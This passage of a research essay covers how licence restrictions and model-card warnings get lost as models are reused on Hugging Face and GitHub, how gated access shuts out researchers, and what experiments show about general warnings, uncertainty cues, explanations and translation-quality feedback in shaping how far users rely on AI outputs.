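The LLaMA leak happened because someone deliberately broke the rules, but limits also disappear through ordinary reuse, which is harder to notice. Developers often take an existing model, train it further for a particular task and publish the result as a new model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face came from which. In about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, the new model had a different licence from its parent. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, which let people do almost anything with the model. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass the agreement on, but developers who replaced it most often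 chose licences with no such conditions.

The parent's model card was also about twice as long as the child's on average, and around 30% of the derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues measured length and wording, so some of the shorter cards may have kept the warnings and dropped technical details. But a card filled in by software is unlikely to describe faults that the new training introduced.

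More licence restrictions disappear when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed popular models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They checked that each project's code loaded the model, then compared the licences. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence omitted restrictions in the model's licence. Developers were least likely to keep licences written specially for AI models, which often forbid particular uses. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with these licences kept a licence of that kind.

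The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When the researchers applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of them. They argue that the older rules miss conditions in AI licences, which commonly require an application to include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. This is reasonable, but a court might not treat every failure to include those terms as a breach. The 0.4% figure is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the compatibility rules. Most of the conflicts also looked avoidable, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of cases. The researchers suspect that many programmers treat a model like any other free software and don't look for special conditions.

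Even permissive licences usually require developers to keep a short copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.75% of applications using models with the proper notice had kept it. The developers knew how to write such notices, since 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own. If so few developers copy a line that is easy to include, they are hardly more likely to copy a page about the model's weaknesses.

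Many models are released without clearly stated limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 21.2% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy. The cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the sample, didn't mention the policy Alibaba had published for them. Cards that discussed safety often used a phrase like "may generate harmful content" without describing any failures the developer had observed.

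A licence and a warning have different purposes. A tourist translating a menu is no worse off if an app omits the licence's ban on military use. The thinner model cards matter more to that tourist. Suppose a developer adapts a translation model for a travel app, and the original card warned against using it for medical texts. The tourist will see that warning at a pharmacy only if the developer keeps it when adapting the model and then shows it in the app.

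Delphi provides a small example of output passed on without its terms. A programmer published an unofficial package, *delphi-ai*, on npm, a site where JavaScript programmers share code. The package let other programs send situations to the Delphi demo and receive verdicts. In the sample code, "Building a rocket" gets the answer "It's impressive" and "Fighting a mummy" gets "It's wrong". The code prints nothing else, so people using a program built on it would have seen neither the demo's three checkboxes nor the note about American crowdworkers. The package's own warnings were for programmers and concerned copyright and the possibility that the service would shut down.

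The package no longer works, and npm lists only 14 downloads a week, so it probably reached few people. Because it only passed questions to Ai2's hosted demo, Ai2 could stop the verdicts for everyone by closing the service. Meta could not do this with LLaMA once people had copies of the model.

### Who is shut out?

Critics object that restricting access excludes the people most likely to find a developer's mistakes. Delphi's faults became public because anyone could try it, including journalists and philosophers whom Ai2 might not have thought to invite. OpenAI currently limits Daybreak Red, the higher of its two levels of access, to approved organisations, so an independent security researcher cannot apply. Project Genie's first testers had to live in the United States and pay for a subscription.

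Researchers can also be refused access without knowing why. In the Hugging Face post *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, asked Meta to reconsider its rejection of a request to use an image model for robotics research. One post doesn't show how often this happens, or whether Meta had a good reason. When Meta released LLaMA, it made a related complaint that restricted access had "limited researchers' ability to understand" how large language models work. Meta was referring to the cost of training and running such models, which poorer institutions often cannot afford, but refusing an application limits researchers in the same way.

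People who favour staged or structured access reply that developers can give researchers access before the public, as in the staged releases that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* describes, and fix problems at each stage. Ai2's guidelines say that the public may get limited versions of some tools while researchers explore them more freely. Shevlane aimed to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while letting people use the rest.

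This answers the objection only in part, because the developer still decides which researchers to admit. *MAIAM* proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead. That would reduce the conflict of interest, though a university without money for computing would still need help. The case for exclusion is also much stronger for a model that can help people break into computers, where admitting one more stranger carries a real risk, than for one that merely gives wrong answers. An outsider who publishes those wrong answers helps the developer, and a clear notice with open access may serve everyone better.

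None of these studies compares reliance among gated and ungated users, so it is unknown whether gating makes people rely on a system more appropriately. The large studies of Hugging Face and GitHub examined licences and documents, and the developers' announcements report who got access but not how often those people accepted a wrong answer. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret. If Daybreak's users caught more errors than the public, the reason could be the training they had before they applied.

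## Does a general warning change how far people rely on an AI system?

Researchers have tested warnings much more thoroughly than access gating. A general warning changes what people do only if they see it, read it, understand it, believe that it applies to them and act on it. If half of the remaining users dropped out at each step, about 3% would act on the warning. Studies of online contracts cover the early steps, and experiments with AI systems cover the later ones.

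### Who reads the terms?

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part. If ChatGPT's first million users had behaved the same way, one or two thousand would have opened the terms. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since online shoppers can reach them easily.

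A click-through agreement at least puts the terms on the screen. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. 98% of participants missed clauses that would pass their data to their employers and take their first-born child as payment.

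At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 210 words in 51 seconds. The 51-second average probably overstates how long a typical person read, because a few patient readers can raise an average a lot. Still, a developer could fit a useful notice into the first 210 words. Few readers would reach the fifth section of Ai2's terms, which contains its frank statement about reliability.

### Noticing a short notice

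Short notices beside the output avoid the problem of length, but people can still overlook them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 1,851 Americans a moral dilemma and a transcript of advice about it. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT, which they introduced as "an AI-powered chatbot", and others that it came from a moral adviser. Afterwards, only 767 participants (41%) correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. The task took about five minutes and contained little else to read, so people with work to finish might well notice even less.

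People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, which researchers call habituation or alarm fatigue. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of this, but the evidence is weak. The study asked 52 participants to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much participants thought it had influenced them. For the texts about AI, they rated its influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it was in a banner and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Todkar takes this as a sign that people ignore banners. A simpler explanation is that the question measured very little, since participants gave a similar rating when there was no disclaimer to influence them.

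Habituation is still plausible, but most experiments on AI warnings last less than half an hour, which is too short to detect it. If it does occur, those experiments overestimate the effect of a permanent warning under a chat window.

Even people who notice a warning may take it as reassurance. In the open comments that Todkar collected, some participants treated the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or aware of its limits, and one wrote that it had increased their confidence. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". It would be a serious problem if it were common, but a few comments are too little evidence that it is, and participants trusted the texts about AI slightly less than the other texts.

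### Trust falls more easily than influence

A brief warning often doesn't change even people's stated opinions of a system. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data. The disclaimer made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. The information was correct, though, so participants who believed it despite the disclaimer made no mistake. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-written scientific texts, in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people judged the text.

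Longer warnings do reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes, under a chat window with five conversations about health. The other four went through a set of cards before seeing the same conversations. Each risk card named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. People had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

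The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group that saw only the usual line, the people who understood AI least had the most trust and confidence. People who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking felt less confident.

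Every group in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw some warning, so the study cannot show whether the usual warning has any effect. It also measured attitudes, not reliance.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system that people trust less also influences them less. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which flattered them and took their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three permanent banners above the chat. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added to this warning that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the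 right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners reduced trust, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18, and made people a little less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Neither of these two significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

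The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only slightly more, 0.11. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. For three of the four results on the stronger banners, the margin of error extends beyond 0.15, so a small benefit remains possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

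One reason may be that people think the warning is meant for others. Krügel and colleagues gave participants advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT had argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how the researchers worded the question. The advice had a strong effect, and when the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, it changed which answer most people gave. Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice, while only 67% thought this was true of the other participants.

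Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference to its influence. In the bridge version, the advice seemed to have somewhat less effect when people knew that it came from a chatbot, but the difference just missed statistical significance. There was no sign of a difference in the version where people only had to pull a switch. Krügel and colleagues counted only the 767 people who had correctly identified the adviser and the advice, so inattention cannot explain the result. The result gives some support to Karlan's prediction that people would take Delphi's verdicts seriously despite the disclaimers. However, Krügel's team told people only where the advice came from and did not warn them that it might be wrong.

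### Experiments that measure reliance

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for general warnings. Its 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered once alone, then again after seeing advice from the model GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the LSAT questions. One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that only implied the answer.

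The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when their own first answer had been different. The last column divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean people could not tell right advice from wrong.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
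| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio. If it had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in 25. The other two made people reject more wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more right advice.

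The disclaimer did not have the same success with the jars. People relied on helpful advice, meaning they moved more than halfway towards it, 80% of the time without the disclaimer and 74% with it. For unhelpful advice, the figures were 61% and 53%. The disclaimer may have made people more cautious about both kinds of advice, but it did not significantly help them tell the two apart.

There are reasons to be careful with the LSAT result. Bo, Wan and Anderson compared 12 such ratios with those for plain advice, so one positive result at this level could be luck. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the number of correct final answers. And everyone had to answer alone first, so they had already thought about the question, unlike many chatbot users.

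If the effect is real, it is most likely because people could act on the disclaimer in the LSAT task but not in the jar task. Someone who is told to verify an argument can reread the question and look for a flaw, but nobody can verify the number of chickpeas in a photograph when most of them are hidden. The researchers suggest instead that the advice about the jars was longer and took more effort to follow. On either explanation, using a translation from a language you can't read is more like the jar task than the LSAT task.

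A classroom experiment gives weaker support. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot tutor to students on a university database course in Canada for an assignment, which 199 students completed. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information. The tutor often gave poor help with the first question, so students who used it to revise their answers lost marks on average. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who saw the reminders also wrote somewhat longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained their problems more carefully.

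Because so much of the tutor's advice was bad, anything that made students ignore it would have improved their scores. The experiment cannot show whether the same reminders would also have made them ignore good advice. The students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale while their marks fell, so most had not noticed that the tutor was misleading them.

Other experiments have found no effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes one by Kıyak and colleagues, in which medical students made diagnoses with ChatGPT. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far the students took its advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements written by an AI. Blanchard and colleagues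 compared 18 studies and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

Their review also explains that the results are hard to interpret because most of the studies record only the final decision. A person may doubt an answer and use it anyway because checking is too much trouble, or check it and fail to find the mistake. When a warning fails, the studies usually cannot show whether people never became suspicious or were suspicious but had no way to find out more.

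### Uncertainty, explanations and sources

A developer can also put the uncertainty in the answer itself. *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often.

Confident wording has the opposite effect. In experiments reported in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people saw a geography question and the start of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. They relied more on strongly worded answers than on weak or moderate ones in all the languages tested.

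Expressions of uncertainty are useful only if the system is wrong more often when it sounds unsure. "I'm not sure" at the start of every answer would be a general warning. A system that sounded sure of everything would encourage people to accept its mistakes.

People also respond to the reasons a system gives. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The first two columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from these rates, show how many of 100 questions people would get wrong if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

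| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Mistakes per 100 if Theta is right 50% of the time | Mistakes per 100 if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 56 | 37 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 52 | 28 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47 | 31 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49 | 26 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. But sources alone give the best result only if Theta is often wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, people make fewer mistakes with both sources and an explanation, because the main risk is then that they reject a right answer. The last column assumes that people would respond to a more accurate system in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test.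 Still, the design that works best for an unreliable prototype may not be the best one after the developer improves it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% of the time if they had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, but they still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Links to poor sources could do harm, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

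Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the 12 questions had self-contradictory explanations, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. But a contradiction gives readers evidence about that particular answer, and they can notice it without outside knowledge. A fluent mistranslation usually contains no such contradiction.

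### When is caution worth what it costs?

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system produces 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. A user who cannot tell them apart accepts 90% of each group without a warning and 80% of each group with a general warning. With a signal specific to each output, the same user accepts 85% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
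|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| General warning | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Output-specific signal | 765 | 40 | 95% |

With the general warning, the user rejects 10 wrong outputs and 90 good ones. The outputs the user still accepts are no more reliable than before. With the signal, the user rejects 50 wrong outputs and 45 good ones.

Whether either is worth having depends on the stakes. Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a right output and *c* the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with rejecting it. If the chance that an output is right is *p*, then accepting it brings an average gain of

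*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Rejecting it brings zero, so accepting pays when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Rearranged, this gives

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a tourist finds a bad meal as unpleasant as a good one is pleasant, then *c* equals *b*, and a menu translation is worth using if it is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake on a medicine label would do 50 times as much harm as a correct translation would do good, the translation is worth using only if it is right more than 98% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time is reliable enough for the menu but much too unreliable for the medicine label.

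In the example, the general warning saves 10*c* and loses 90*b*, so it helps only if *c* is more than nine times *b*. The rule for accepting has the same threshold. When *p* is 90%, a user who cannot tell the outputs apart should reject all of them if *c* is above that threshold and accept all of them if it is below. Making such a user slightly more cautious is therefore never the best outcome. The signal helps at much lower stakes, because 50*c* exceeds 45*b* as soon as *c* is more than 0.9 times *b*.

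Users lose more from indiscriminate caution when a system is more accurate. If 99% of outputs were right, a general warning that made users rely less on all outputs equally would help only if a wrong output did more than 99 times as much harm as a right one did good.

A general warning can still help if it persuades people with a lot at stake not to use the system at all. It can also correct a mistaken belief about *p*. Suppose an error would do 20 times as much harm as a correct output does good, so the system has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth relying on. A user who believes it is right 99% of the time will accept its output, and will rightly stop doing so on learning that the true figure is 90%. The words "can make mistakes" don't include that figure, so a notice meant to correct such a belief should state the error rate.

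The warning is also useful if it makes people check. A user who accepts everything loses an average of (1 − *p*)*c* per output to errors. If the system is worth using, a reliable check is worthwhile when it costs less than this. With *p* at 90% and *c* at five times *b*, the limit is half of *b* per output. Someone who reads both languages may be able to check by glancing at the original. Someone who doesn't may have to find and pay a translator, which could easily cost more than the translation is worth to them.

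### The case for general warnings

A developer can write a general warning in a minute without knowing which outputs are wrong, whereas a signal that flags particular outputs may be worse than none if it is often mistaken. General warnings also take users very little time. Bo, Wan and Anderson found that people spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on plain advice, while highlighting uncertain words slowed them down and made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. For similar reasons, Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a "low-effort method" to reduce over-reliance.

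Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest that disclaimers are most useful for new users and for tools that people use only occasionally, before alarm fatigue sets in. Many users of a research prototype are new or occasional users. The researchers' experiment tested almost exactly this situation, with four questions in about ten minutes, so the positive LSAT result may apply better to a new demo than to a chatbot that someone uses every day.

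There is some evidence that warnings can put people off the riskiest uses. After seeing the risk cards, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues were less inclined to prefer AI to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment or health condition. Their preferences for companionship and for advice on healthy living hardly changed. This roughly follows the rule about *b* and *c*, since a wrong answer about medication can do far more harm than one about what to eat for breakfast. But the participants reported only what they would be comfortable doing, and they had read several cards with examples of bad medical answers, so a single line under a chat window may not have the same effect.

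That a general warning is easy to add can also be a drawback, if developers or lawmakers add one and do nothing more. Legislators in the United States have proposed warning labels for chatbots, and Ibrahim and colleagues fear that such labels offer "a false sense of protection". An ineffective label does harm only if it replaces work on the model or on a better signal.

Experimental evidence also supports specific notices like the limits in NLLB-200's model card. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tends to fail in three kinds of task, and that people became better at finding errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Such a notice takes more work than a general warning only because the developer first has to find out where the AI makes mistakes.

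## Can users tell when a machine translation is wrong, and what helps them?

Most users read only one of the two languages, so they cannot fully check a translation even when a notice tells them to. A reader can judge only whether the translation is fluent and makes sense, and a sender has only the original to go by. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) adds that developers struggle to tell either kind of user how good a translation is, because translation is nuanced and depends on context.

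### Fluent mistakes cost little trust

In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how readers react to different translation errors. In the study, 89 people in the United States read five machine translations of news passages and rated their trust in the system. After each one, they also saw a human translation of the same passage. The fourth machine translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for a third. The other four were the same for everyone and had no serious errors.

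Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage, then recovered as soon as readers saw a good one. After the misleading passage it fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the group that saw no error. Readers did not lower their rating of the misleading translation even after seeing the human translation.

The pilot used only one example of each error, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers understood the human translation well enough to notice the mistake. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers failed a simple question about it, so they had good reason to distrust it. The translations came from 2016 systems. Today's systems produce far fewer clumsy sentences, so readers have lost much of the one warning sign they responded to.

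A fluent mistake can mislead readers, as a more recent experiment shows. For *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate an Australian state government's earthquake advice into Spanish and Chinese. They then asked native-speaking students what the instructions meant, without showing them the English. The original warns people not to shelter in a doorway unless it is strong and close by. The Spanish version used *puerta*, which means "door", and only 44% of the Spanish readers understood the instruction. Others thought it told them not to open a door, or not to walk through one. A third of the Chinese readers also misunderstood their version. Only five Spanish readers and no Chinese readers chose "not sure".

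These figures make GPT-4o look worse than it was, because the researchers cut the text from 892 words to 442 and kept the passages they suspected of containing errors. On the other hand, many of the readers were training to be translators and read the text in a classroom, and people in an earthquake would probably read less carefully.

Knowing a little of the original language doesn't help users much. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not errors of meaning. The researchers told visitors after each choice whether they had picked the right photograph. Visitors misled by a mistranslation were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but the comparison didn't help unless their Spanish was good. Misled visitors were also slightly less willing to use the tool again than those who had seen harmless errors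 of meaning (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). Outside an experiment, few people would find out that a translation had misled them, so they would often not become even slightly more cautious.

Some users test a translator before they trust it, but the material they choose reveals little about how well it works. When the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu added a built-in translator, people tried it on codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) suggests that when these tests succeed, users may conclude that the translator works equally well on everyday language.

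### An experiment with four kinds of feedback

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people who can read the original but not the translation. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants imagined passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. For each one, they chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same pair with feedback on the translation's quality and answered both questions again. Bilingual annotators had already classed ten of the translations as safe to share and ten as not.

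Each participant received one of four kinds of feedback throughout, so about 18 people saw each kind.

Error highlights marked possible mistakes in the Spanish text. They came from a quality estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct version. The colour of each highlight showed whether the model rated the error minor, major or critical.

A second group read a short explanation in English, in which the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation.

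The third group saw a backtranslation, for which the researchers used Google Translate.

The fourth group saw a question-and-answer table. Llama 3 wrote questions about the English sentence and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. The table showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

Highlights and explanations give users a judgment about the translation, but backtranslations and tables only give them something to compare, so they have to decide for themselves whether a difference matters.

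### How a table exposes an error

The researchers' instructions to Llama 3 included this sample sentence: "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold." Suppose, as an invented mistake, that the Spanish version reads *Algunos pacientes tienen síntomas muy graves, similares a un resfriado*. A reader without Spanish sees a well-formed sentence of about the right length. But *graves* means "severe", and the backtranslation would be "Some patients have very severe symptoms, similar to a cold." The table would then look like this:

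| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms | Blue |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold | Orange |

A highlight could at best mark the word *graves*, which the user doesn't understand. One participant complained that highlights were useless for this reason. An explanation might identify the mistake or wrongly describe the sentence as correct, and the user could not tell whether the explanation was right. The backtranslation contains all the evidence, but the user has to spot one changed word in a sentence that otherwise matches, whereas the table puts the change on its own line.

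Tables can still miss errors. Llama 3 wrote between two and three questions per sentence on average, and a mistake stays hidden if no question covers it. The tables also depend on the backtranslation, which may correct a mistake in the translation or introduce a new one.

Even a perfect backtranslation would not reveal some misunderstandings. The earthquake advice told drivers to stop, then "proceed cautiously" once the shaking was over. GPT-4o's Spanish, *Continúa con precaución*, would probably come back as "Continue with caution". Yet 73% of the Spanish readers thought it meant they should go on being careful, and only 25% thought they should drive on. The mistake was fairly harmless, since it would leave people parked, but an English speaker comparing the two English versions would have had no reason to suspect it.

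### What improved, and by how much

Ki and colleagues measured decision accuracy, which is the share of decisions that agreed with the bilingual annotators. Their main measure of appropriate reliance was confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / 5

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *c*ᵢ is the person's confidence in decision *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the decision is right and −1 if it is wrong. A right decision made with full confidence scores 1 point, and a wrong one made with a confidence of 2 scores −0.4. Someone who guessed at random would average about zero.

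| Feedback | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | CWA before | CWA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Every kind of feedback significantly improved both measures, except for highlights. The group given tables had the highest final scores, and Ki and colleagues conclude that tables helped most.

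The table group was already more accurate than the others before seeing any feedback, which accounts for part of its final lead. It finished 11.8 percentage points ahead of the highlights group but had started 6.6 points ahead. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 points, slightly less than the 11.3-point rise with backtranslation, and the final difference between these two groups was not significant. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with highlights (5.4 points) and explanations (5.9 points).

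Some of each gain may have come from the chance to think again. Nobody looked at the sentences a second time without feedback, so the experiment can't show how large this effect was. The confidence-weighted score can also rise when people become more confident but make the same decisions. For someone who is right 65% of the time, it rises from 0.18 to 0.30 when their confidence goes up from 3 to 5.

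It is more informative to look at good and bad translations separately. The first row of the next table combines all four groups.

| | Good translations shared | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Tables and backtranslations helped people share good translations and hold back bad ones. Explanations helped people hold back bad translations, but those people shared slightly fewer good ones than participants did without help. Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, far more than a good system would produce, so that drop would matter more in practice. If 90% were good and people behaved in the same way, they would make about 29 mistakes per 100 translations with either explanations or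 no feedback, 21 with backtranslations and 17 with tables.

Participants did not see this weakness in the explanations, which they rated as helpful as tables, at 4.39 out of 5. Yet explanations led them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for tables and 7.2% for backtranslations. A language model's fluent assessment can mislead people just as a fluent translation can.

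Even with tables, people would have shared 31% of the bad translations, nearly all of which contained errors that the researchers classed as critical. The errors were also artificial, because the researchers had made them by altering correct translations, for instance by changing or omitting something. A single clean change like this is likely to show up in a backtranslation, but real mistakes can be vaguer, like the Spanish instruction to drivers.

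### Does backtranslation inform people or just reassure them?

Two earlier experiments were less favourable to backtranslation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants typed in English and could reword their text until they were happy with the translation. Depending on the task, they saw a backtranslation, highlights on words likely to cause trouble, suggested paraphrases, or a combination of these.

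Backtranslation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. It sometimes helped, as when one person wrote "I teach my son English" and the software chose the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. But another person made a translation worse by replacing "has expired" with "is out of date".

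Higher confidence may have been justified here, because native speakers rated the translations 4.19 out of 5 on average, while people's average confidence was only 3.59. It is more worrying that confidence barely correlated with quality (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

The highlights did not help either, and the software that placed them was poor at finding mistranslated words. Ki and colleagues used a much newer model four years later, but they highlighted words that their participants couldn't read. Neither experiment tested accurate highlights on text that participants could read.

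In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied a decision with higher stakes, whether physicians would give a machine translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The 65 physicians, who knew no Chinese, saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. They decided on each translation first without help, then again with either a backtranslation or a quality estimate in words, such as "retains most of the meaning of the source".

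Quality estimates raised confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. But backtranslation worked better for the translations that bilingual physicians had rated as risky. For an instruction to take two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a backtranslation rightly held back the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

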